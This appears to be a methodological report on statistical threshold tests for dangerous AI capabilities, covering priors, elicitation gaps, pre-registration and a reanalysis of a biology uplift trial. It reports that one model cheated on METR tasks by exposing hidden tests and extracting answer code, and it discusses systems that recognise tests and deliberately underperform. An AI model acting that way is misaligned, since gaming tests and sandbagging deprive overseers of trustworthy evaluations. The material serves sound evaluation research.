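Ji distinguishes repeated looks at one question from tests of several different questions, for which Bayesians often use a hierarchical prior. Suppose one capability scores 9 out of 20 and the other four score close to zero. If the low scores give the high-scoring capability roughly a Beta(1, 9) prior, the probability that it exceeds the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.83. This adjustment prevents some false alarms from lucky scores, but it can also hide a real capability, as in the malware example.

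### Carrying results from one model to the next

A developer that has tested an earlier model might use that model's posterior as the prior for its successor. This would be correct if both models had the same θ. If the successor is more capable, the developer would be counting the earlier model's failures as if they were the successor's.

In the next table, each earlier model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the evaluator carries all those results forward at full weight. The new model has a true success rate of 40%, and c is 0.10.

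| Earlier models carried forward | Successes the new model needs in 20 attempts | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 3 | 0.4% |
| One | 5 | 5% |
| Two | 7 | 25% |
| Three | 9 | 60% |

Each harmless generation of models makes it harder to detect that the next one has crossed the threshold. The evaluator may eventually detect the crossing, but only after more tests or a further increase in capability.

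Drug researchers have developed several ways to discount old data. A *power prior* counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one. A *robust prior* mixes the old posterior with an uninformative prior, so that old data lose influence when they conflict with the new results. If the new model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, the exceedance probability is 0.94 with a uniform prior and 0.55 with one earlier model's data carried forward at full weight. An even mixture of those two priors gives 0.85. Old successes are usually safer to carry forward than old failures, because a stronger successor can probably still do what its predecessor did.

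*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a theoretical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han from 2024, examines how such delays arise. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and lets danger rise by one unit per step of AI progress. Its estimate of danger, the highest level that any test detects, tends to be too low. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit, the chance of missing the crossing altogether, after danger has risen d units past the threshold, is:

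exp(−k × d)

With sensitive tests, evaluators detect the crossing about half a step late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they detect it 1.5 steps late on average and miss just under 10% of crossings. If the tests also become nearly useless above level 6, evaluators miss 40% of crossings with the less sensitive set but only about 10% with the more sensitive one. If the threshold itself is above level 6, they miss more than 80% even with the more sensitive set.

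Bova and his co-authors also warn that biases accumulate when evaluators predict the next model's danger from earlier estimates that were too low. Relying on the past trend also makes evaluators slow to notice an acceleration. They recommend dividing a testing budget between tests near the current estimate and harder tests for more severe capabilities. Their numbers are illustrative, and they found it difficult to translate real evaluations into detection rates. Their model also assumes there are no false positives, so it can't show how many false alarms more sensitive testing would cause.

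More recent work uses results from earlier models to choose test questions for a new one, without assuming that the new model resembles them. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) compiles results from more than 4,400 models on over 21,500 questions, and uses such records to predict which questions a new model will get right. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use those predictions to choose questions and to build an interval that the evaluator can check after every answer. Poor predictions slow the test down, but the chance that the interval ever excludes the model's true average still stays below a set limit.

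That makes their method attractive when capability is changing quickly. However, its guarantee covers only the average over a fixed set of questions, not new tasks. In their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than the adaptive methods.

### Choosing the next prompt

An evaluator can also use the results so far on the model being tested to decide what to test next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt its own success rate with a beta posterior, then estimate how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen level, such as 90%.

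If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt is above that level, the prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. This contribution is 0.25 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.05 when γ is 0.95. For each prompt, the method calculates how much one more attempt would reduce this variance on average. It then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction, updates the posterior and repeats the calculation.

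This method took 43% to 44% fewer attempts than cycling through all the prompts on two agent benchmarks, and less than half as many on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. When the level was 95%, it gave no clear advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. The model refused most of the requests nearly every time, and confirming such high refusal rates took many attempts with either method. When the level was 80% or lower, the method took 54% to 84% fewer attempts.

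Kher and colleagues measured how quickly the estimated count approached the count from all their data, not how often a threshold verdict would be wrong. An evaluator who combined their method with a stopping rule would still need to simulate the two together. The results would also apply only to the benchmark's prompts.

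## When the computed probability is misleading

An exceedance probability accounts for chance in which tasks the evaluator drew and how each attempt turned out. The calculation assumes that the set-up brought out what the system can do, that the system tried, that the tasks resemble the real threat, that the scoring was right, and that the statistical model fits. Running more attempts reduces the uncertainty due to chance but doesn't correct errors in these assumptions, so a long test can leave evaluators nearly certain of a wrong answer.

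### Scoring: three estimates from one set of runs

In June, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

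The table applies a rule with hypothetical values of 40 hours for τ and 0.10 for c. The probabilities are rough because they are calculated as if METR's intervals, which come from resampling the tasks and attempts, described a posterior.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Probability that θ is above 40 hours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 0.03 | Not crossed |
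| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 0.6 to 0.75 | Crossed |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not published | Not computable, but the estimate is almost seven times τ | Crossed |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which favours a verdict of "not crossed" because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success favours "crossed". Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have found those tasks no harder than the rest, but a model may well cheat mostly when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which helps explain an interval that extends to more than five working years.

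METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on METR's judgement rather than on the calculation. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

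An evaluator can check whether disputed attempts affect the verdict by scoring them all as failures and then all as successes. If the verdict changes, the evaluator needs to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

### A curve that extends beyond its data

A 40-hour threshold is also a problem because none of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. In its January description of the current task suite, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. Any probability that a model has crossed the threshold therefore depends on the shape of the curve that METR fits to shorter tasks.

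In a March note, METR (2026) examined how its time-horizon estimates depend on its modelling assumptions. METR had just corrected an unintended penalty that made its fitted curves too shallow, and the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It then fitted other reasonable curves to the same data. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, the 50% horizons from these curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2.

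In one of the checks, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the record had improved. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the estimated horizon shorter. A rule with τ at 10 hours would have declared the threshold crossed for the weaker record and might not have for the better one.

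Task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the lengths of the tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizon estimates for the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon estimates changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

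| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks, standard curve | 12 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR warns against relying on the noise correction, which is very uncertain. Leaving out the public tasks isn't clearly an improvement either, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also found that estimates based on reasonable choices generally stayed within its published intervals. Those intervals include uncertainty from the selection of tasks, which METR regards as the largest source. But they don't include the choice of curve or the noise in task lengths, and most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. The standard method therefore probably leans towards declaring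 a threshold crossed for recent models.

The computed probability may be misleading if an AI model fails tasks on which the fitted curve gives it a near-certain chance of success, or if the estimate changes under a different curve that fits about as well. METR tested its curves by leaving out a whole family of related tasks, fitting the rest, and predicting the results it had left out. Curves with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. This test can reveal a poor curve within the range of task lengths used, but checking the curve beyond that range requires longer tasks.

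### Under-elicitation

A test with less elicitation than a real attacker would use gives too low a success rate, so the rule is more likely to miss a crossed threshold. Much of the recent evidence on the size of this effect concerns token budgets, the limits evaluators usually set on how many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) each attempt can use. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the leading models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. A threshold between those lengths would be judged crossed at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example in which a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. In the running example,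 where τ is 25%, that increase would take a system from well below the threshold to above it.

The gain from a larger inference compute budget varies greatly between kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
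|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the two software benchmarks had less room to gain because their usual budgets are already large. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, which overstates the performance of a model that can't identify its correct answers. An attacker can often identify them by checking whether the attack worked. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined attacker could get more out of the same models.

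A model that reaches its budget limit might not do better with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, yet a substantially larger budget made almost no difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that on a cyber defence test the best model used about a tenth of the tokens that some weaker models did.

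A better sign of under-elicitation is a success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out. The evaluator can keep raising the budget until the rate levels off. This is affordable for some tasks. UK AISI's attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Matching an attacker who can retrain the model or build special tools is harder. One developer, whose framework is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), asks evaluators to extrapolate to the resources that such attackers would have. The evaluator must then estimate the remaining gap.

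### Systems that recognise a test

Some AI systems can tell a test from ordinary use, and such a system may deliberately perform below its ability when tested. This pushes the verdict towards "not crossed". It is worse than ordinary under-elicitation because deliberate failures look like any others, and each one raises the posterior probability that the system is harmless.

Recognising a test is not evidence that a system underperformed in it, but a system may also recognise a test without saying so. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Evaluators can look for signs of a problem in the system's written reasoning, or compare its test results with what it does in real work. O'Brien recommends keeping that reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators deeper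 access to models, and monitoring systems after release. These measures might reveal a problem, but evaluators could not use them to work out what the score would otherwise have been.

### Tasks that differ from the threat

Unrepresentative tasks can make the verdict wrong in either direction. METR (2026) reported that its time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. An evaluator who applied the software horizon to an attack that requires operating graphical programs would be much too ready to declare a threshold crossed. METR also points out that developers train models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade, so tests made of such tasks tend to overstate performance on messier work.

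The computed probability can also mislead when the tests are too easy. The longest task in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite takes 12 hours, and two recent models almost always succeeded at the suite's longest tasks. Those results can show that a model is above a low threshold, but they can't locate its limit. Test format may matter too, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice questions will mischaracterise dangerous capabilities, although it extrapolates this from results on other safety benchmarks.

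If the test includes the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can reweight the results. Suppose a system breaks into 40% of small-business networks and 10% of hospital networks, and the test has equal numbers of each. The average success rate is 25%. If four fifths of real targets were hospitals, the relevant average would be 16%. But attackers choose their targets, and one who can pick small businesses would succeed 40% of the time. Reweighting can't make up for kinds of target missing from the test, so the evaluator has to add those tasks.

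### Adding a parameter for the elicitation gap

An evaluator who can't remove a failure can still include it in the calculation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, model a test score as the sum of true capability, systematic shifts from things like phrasing, settings and context, and random error. The evaluator can't separate capability from the shifts using the results alone, so they have to assume something about the shifts. For differences in phrasing, Jo and Wilson assume the shifts average out to zero. That would be a poor assumption for elicitation, because too little elicitation effort mostly lowers the score.

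One way to adapt their idea to a capability threshold is:

log-odds(θ) = log-odds(φ) + δ

Here φ is the success rate under test conditions, θ is the rate a real attacker would achieve, and δ is the elicitation gap, which has its own prior. Odds are successes divided by failures, and doubling them raises a success rate from about 14% to 25%. So if an attacker would have twice the odds seen in testing, an evaluator who wants to know whether θ is above 25% must check whether φ is above about 14%.

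Suppose a system succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, the capability threshold τ is 25%, the probability cutoff c is 0.10, and the prior on the measured success rate φ is uniform. If an attacker would have the same odds of success as the evaluator, the probability that the system exceeds the threshold is 0.07, so the evaluator clears it. If the attacker's odds were certain to be double the evaluator's, the probability would be 0.41. An evaluator who is unsure whether the odds double should average the two probabilities, weighted by how likely the doubling is.

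| Chance that the attacker's odds are double | Exceedance probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 | Not crossed |
| 5% | 0.09 | Not crossed |
| 20% | 0.14 | Crossed |
| 50% | 0.24 | Crossed |

The verdict changes once the chance of a doubling reaches about 8%. That chance is plausible for a cyber test with a small budget, since the rise from 5% to 30% in UK AISI's illustration would multiply the odds by about eight.

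The 20 results provide no information about δ, and neither would more attempts under the same conditions, because the evaluator never tested the system with as much effort as an attacker would use. If a system's true success rate in testing is 10%, and there is a 20% chance that an attacker would have four times the odds of success, the exceedance probability approaches 0.20 as the number of attempts grows, and no amount of testing at that budget can clear the system.

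The evaluator can base the prior for δ, the performance gap between low and high effort, on systems tested at both. Older systems may make this estimate too small, since UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing power. Testing the new model at a high budget on even part of the task set would be better evidence than any record of earlier models.

### Averaging over statistical models

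If several statistical models are plausible, the evaluator can compute the exceedance probability under each and take a weighted average:

Pr(θ > τ | data) = w₁ × Pr(θ > τ | data, model 1) + w₂ × Pr(θ > τ | data, model 2) + …

The weights in model averaging add up to one and reflect how credible each statistical model is given the data, or how well it predicts results left out of the fit. METR compared curves in this way but didn't average them.

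Its estimates for Opus 4.6 illustrate the effect of averaging the two curves. The standard curve gives a horizon of 12 hours, and the curve with a common slope gives about 8.4 hours. Suppose that τ is 10 hours and that each estimate has a 95% interval running from half the estimate to twice the estimate. The exceedance probabilities are then about 0.70 and 0.31, so an evaluator with c at 0.50 would declare the threshold crossed under the first curve but not the second. If the evaluator gives the common-slope curve two thirds of the weight because it predicted better, the averaged probability is 0.44, which is below the cutoff. With c at 0.10, the evaluator would declare the threshold crossed whatever the weights.

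Averaging the candidate curves can't correct an error they all share, such as inflated task lengths. The weights are also least trustworthy for thresholds beyond the longest task, because curves that predict the available results equally well can diverge widely there.

### Bounds over a set of priors

An evaluator who can't defend a single prior can use a set of them and report the lowest and highest exceedance probabilities that result. This approach is called *imprecise probability*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a hierarchical model and with weights for how people use a system. The paper applies this method to ordinary coding and reading benchmarks, not to a danger threshold.

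In the elicitation example, suppose that advisers put the chance of a doubling anywhere from 5% to 50%.

| Successes in 20 attempts | Lowest exceedance probability | Highest exceedance probability | Verdict with c at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | Just under 0.10 | Not crossed under any prior in the set |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | Depends on the prior |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | Crossed under every prior in the set |

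The advisers' disagreement affects the verdict only at 2 successes. In that case, the evaluator could hold the system for a better test. If missing a crossed threshold is worse than declaring one falsely, the evaluator could instead use the upper bound and declare the threshold crossed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain how to turn a vague belief into a set of priors. For instance, an evaluator who expects a success rate between 80% and 90% could let the first parameter of a beta distribution range from 8 to 18 and the second from 2 to 4. But those ranges also include Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of 67%, so the evaluator should check the extreme combinations before adopting a set. If the set is too wide, almost every result depends on the prior. They also treat the scoring as given and leave uncertainty about it to future work.

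### Whether this lets judgement back in

A developer could fairly object that including the gap δ brings back the judgement that a rule fixed in advance was supposed to limit. Nobody can estimate δ from the test results, so whoever sets its prior can largely choose the verdict.

Leaving δ out is also a judgement, because it assumes with certainty that an attacker would do no better than the evaluator. UK AISI's cyber results contradict that assumption. Evaluators also tend to fall back on judgement when the numbers fail, as METR did when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, and by then everyone can see which way that will push the verdict. An outside body can instead publish the prior for δ before the test. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, any dispute would then be about whether the chance of a doubling is above or below 8%, and the evaluator could partly settle that by running the same tasks with a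 larger budget.

This reply is convincing only for measurable gaps. Nobody has a comparable record of how far systems hold back when they recognise a test, so a prior for that would be little more than a guess. If there are signs that a system held back, the evaluator should say that the test can't support clearing the system, rather than report a precise probability.

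## Writing the plan and applying it to a published trial

An evaluator can change a verdict by redefining θ, choosing another prior, adding a check halfway through or rescoring a few runs. A plan written before testing removes most of this freedom, as long as outsiders can confirm its date and compare it with the final report. Drug companies already write such plans. For AI evaluations, *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-phase protocol that runs from setting goals to reviewing the results. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, the evaluator deposits the plan in a repository that date-stamps it.

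### What the plan fixes

The table shows what a plan could contain for the 20-attempt test used throughout.

| What the plan fixes | Entry for the 20-attempt test |
|---|---|
| θ | Chance that one attempt at a new task of this kind succeeds, for a stated model version, set of tools and token budget |
| τ | 25%, with the reasoning about the threat that led to it |
| Statistical model and analysis prior | Independent attempts, uniform prior |
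| c and its cost argument | 0.10, because a miss would cost nine times as much as a false alarm |
| Sample size and checks | 20 tasks with one attempt each, and no check before the end |
| Error rates, with the simulation report and code | False alarms in 32% of tests at θ = 10%, misses in 0.4% of tests at θ = 40% |
| Sensitivity analyses | Repeat with a Beta(1, 9) prior, and with a 20% chance that an attacker would have double the odds of success |
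| What follows each verdict | 3 or more successes: safeguards before release. 2 or fewer: release without them |
| Deviations | Rules for broken tasks and disputed runs, and a dated log of all other changes |

The evaluator can run the sensitivity analyses before testing, because only 21 scores are possible. With the sceptical Beta(1, 9) prior, declaring the threshold crossed takes 4 successes instead of 3. With the allowance for a stronger attacker, it takes only 2. The plan can therefore state in advance that the verdict will depend on these assumptions only if the score is 2 or 3.

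Most of these entries have a counterpart in the FDA's draft guidance. A company has to justify both numbers in its success criterion, the equivalents of τ and c, and state the criterion for every point at which the trial could stop early. It also has to describe any *induced prior*, which is the distribution that the chosen priors imply for a quantity calculated from the parameters. In an uplift study, for example, giving the two groups' success rates independent uniform priors implies a 25% chance, before any data, that the rate in the group with the model is more than double the other group's. The evaluator didn't choose that figure directly, and it could be far too high for a model that has never helped anyone.

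A company that builds its prior from outside data must also describe each source it used, say which sources it left out and why, and discuss evidence that supports scepticism. The same rule would stop an AI developer from basing a reassuring prior on the tests its earlier models failed without mentioning the ones they passed.

Carro and colleagues describe a similar but more general procedure. The evaluator states what would count as success, including how much uncertainty in the estimate is acceptable, and specifies the analysis before registering the plan. The procedure doesn't require a prior or a probability cutoff. The six worked examples include searching for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements and choosing between two face recognition systems, but none concerns a threshold for a dangerous capability.

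Neither document specifies what should follow each verdict. The FDA decides on approval itself after reading the trial report, and Carro and colleagues leave deployment decisions largely outside their protocol. An AI evaluator therefore has to take this entry in the plan from the developer's safety framework, or get the developer to commit to one. Otherwise, the developer could accept the verdict "crossed" and then dispute whether it requires any action.

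### Broken tasks and other deviations

The plan should say how to identify broken tasks and whether to replace them. Suppose a system succeeds on 2 of the 20 tasks, and the evaluator then discovers that a software fault made 2 of the failed tasks impossible. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the exceedance probability is 0.07 and the system is cleared. If the evaluator discards them, the system has 2 successes in 18 attempts, the probability rises to 0.11, and the threshold is declared crossed. Discarding them is better here, since an impossible task provides no information about the system, but an evaluator who decides this after seeing the score is also choosing the verdict. Preferably, the person who identifies broken tasks should not know how the system did on them.

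A plan can't anticipate everything, so Carro and colleagues accept deviations if the evaluator explains them in the final report, which goes into the same repository. They consider a plan with explained deviations better than documenting an evaluation only afterwards, because a well-organised form can make poor methods look respectable.

For dangerous capabilities, publishing the full plan could expose the tasks to future models or give attackers useful information. Carro and colleagues allow a private registration, or one shared only with a trusted outside body. The evaluator could publish θ, τ, the prior, c and the consequences of each verdict, and give the tasks only to the outside body.

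The most likely objection from developers is that they have too little time, since they often test a new model shortly before its release. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit very short timelines and takes more work than ordinary reporting. But a threshold test should be similar from one model to the next, so the developer can write most of the plan once and register only the changes after that. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to speed up its work while maintaining quality.

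### A trial of language models in the laboratory

A large published trial shows how the rule would work on real data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do the kinds of work involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials, and the tasks didn't form a working process.

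The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had no human guidance on the tasks and could attempt each one as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

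The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The primary outcome was completing the middle three, which the researchers call the core sequence. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the one-sided p-value is 0.76.

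The interval includes a doubling of the success rate, so this result doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at the low success rates observed means a ratio of about 1.9.

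Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner on average. The language-model group also had a higher success rate in every other task except DNA assembly, where the models frequently gave wrong sequences and materials. None of the differences in success rates was statistically significant among all participants.

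### What the researchers fixed in advance

Because there were few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in their hierarchical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In a separate analysis, they looked at how far people got in each of the tasks from growing cells to measuring RNA. The posterior probability that language models helped people reach a later step was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

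| Element | When the researchers fixed it |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome and use of a one-sided test | Before the participants began |
| Change from a z-test to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts | After the trial began, before unblinding |
| Lower standard for success in virus production | After the trial ended, before unblinding |
| Time needed to succeed | In the analysis plan, before unblinding |
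| Pooled estimate of 1.42 | Post hoc |
| Progress through the steps of each task | Described as exploratory |

The researchers explained each change of plan. They cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original because participants had been given too little starting material to reach it, and they based the new level on what their own staff could achieve. They still didn't know which group each participant was in, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either group. But in a threshold test, making success easier also changes θ, so the evaluator would have to reconsider τ.

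The probabilities of 81% to 96% are exceedance probabilities with τ set at no effect. An evaluator who compared the 96% with a cutoff of 0.95 could conclude that the models helped with one task, but not that they helped enough to matter. A safety framework that requires safeguards when models give "significant" or "meaningful" help needs a higher τ.

### A hypothetical twofold threshold

Suppose the threshold τ is a doubling of the success rate. The researchers don't report the probability of exceeding it, but an approximation is possible from their interval if the logarithm of the ratio has a roughly normal posterior. The interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is:

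(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 ≈ 0.32

With the curve centred on the published estimate of 1.42, the probabilities of any uplift and of more than twofold uplift are:

Pr(ratio > 1) ≈ Φ(ln 1.42 / 0.32) ≈ 0.86

Pr(ratio > 2) ≈ Φ((ln 1.42 − ln 2) / 0.32) ≈ 0.14

The first agrees with the 85.5% the researchers report, which suggests the approximation is reasonable. Centring the curve on the middle of the interval instead lowers the second to 0.13. The evaluator declares the threshold crossed if c is 0.10, but not if c is 0.95.

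The verdict at the lower cutoff also depends on which θ the evaluator chose. The same hierarchical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing the core sequence. The last row of the table uses only the 4 and 5 completions, without data from the other tasks, and a uniform prior on each group's success rate.

| θ | Estimated ratio | Probability of any uplift | Probability of more than twofold uplift | Verdict with c at 0.10 |
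|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a typical task, pooled | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 0.86 | 0.13 to 0.14 | Crossed |
| Completion of the core sequence, pooled | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 0.78 | 0.07 to 0.09 | Not crossed |
| Completion of the core sequence, counts alone | 0.79 observed | 0.36 | 0.07 | Not crossed |

The two estimates for the core sequence differ because the language-model group's better results on other tasks raise the pooled estimate. They happen to give nearly the same probability of a doubling, since the counts alone give a lower ratio but with much more uncertainty. If one more person in the language-model group had completed the sequence, the probability in the last row would have been 0.11 and the threshold would have been crossed.

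Uplift ratios also have a ceiling, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The highest possible ratio was 1.8 for growing cells and 1.3 for measuring liquids, where about 78% of the internet group succeeded. A twofold threshold makes sense only for tasks that few novices can do unaided, and the plan should list those tasks.

Someone using the researchers' public code could count posterior draws instead of relying on the normal approximation. This would be worth doing for the pooled core-sequence estimate because its approximate probability is close to the cutoff.

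### Why this is not a verdict on the models

The trial wasn't designed to test a threshold. The values of τ and c here are invented, and anyone choosing them now already knows the results. The pooled analysis was also post hoc, and the researchers describe its priors only as weakly informative. With just five tasks, those priors could considerably affect the estimate for a typical new task.

A doubling on these tasks would also be hard to connect to a real threat. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the steps into one process. The researchers warn against concluding that a novice could carry out a complete project. The comparison group used the 2025 internet with language models blocked, whereas OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021.

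Elicitation was limited too. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. People who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. But a determined group with better training or specialised tools might have got more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and developers have since released more capable models.

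The trial is still valuable because it measured what people could do in a laboratory, which a written biology test can't show. Its results also rule out a very large average benefit more convincingly than they rule out a doubling. Under the normal approximation, the probability of more than threefold uplift on a typical task is about 0.01.

### Reporting the result

The FDA asks for a description of the whole posterior as well as a statement of whether the trial met its success criterion. The report should also include results under other reasonable priors, checks of the statistical model's fit, and enough detail to reproduce the calculation, including the random seeds. For a capability threshold, a short table can show most of what a reader needs from the posterior. This one uses the estimate for a typical task and the normal approximation.

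| Success rate with the models, relative to the internet alone | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Lower | 0.14 |
| 1 to 1.5 times as high | 0.43 |
| 1.5 to 2 times as high | 0.29 |
| 2 to 3 times as high | 0.13 |
| More than 3 times as high | 0.01 |

The accompanying text could read:

> The evaluators estimate a 14% probability that access to these models more than doubles a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind. This exceeds their cutoff of 10%, so they declare the twofold threshold crossed. A smaller benefit is the most likely outcome, and the probability of no benefit is also 14%. The evaluators chose the cutoff by treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Readers who think it is less than about six times as bad should reach the opposite verdict, as should those who care only about completing the core sequence, for which the probability is 7% to 9%. The evaluators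 chose the threshold, the cutoff and this measure of success after seeing the results, so the verdict is exploratory and should not decide which safeguards apply.
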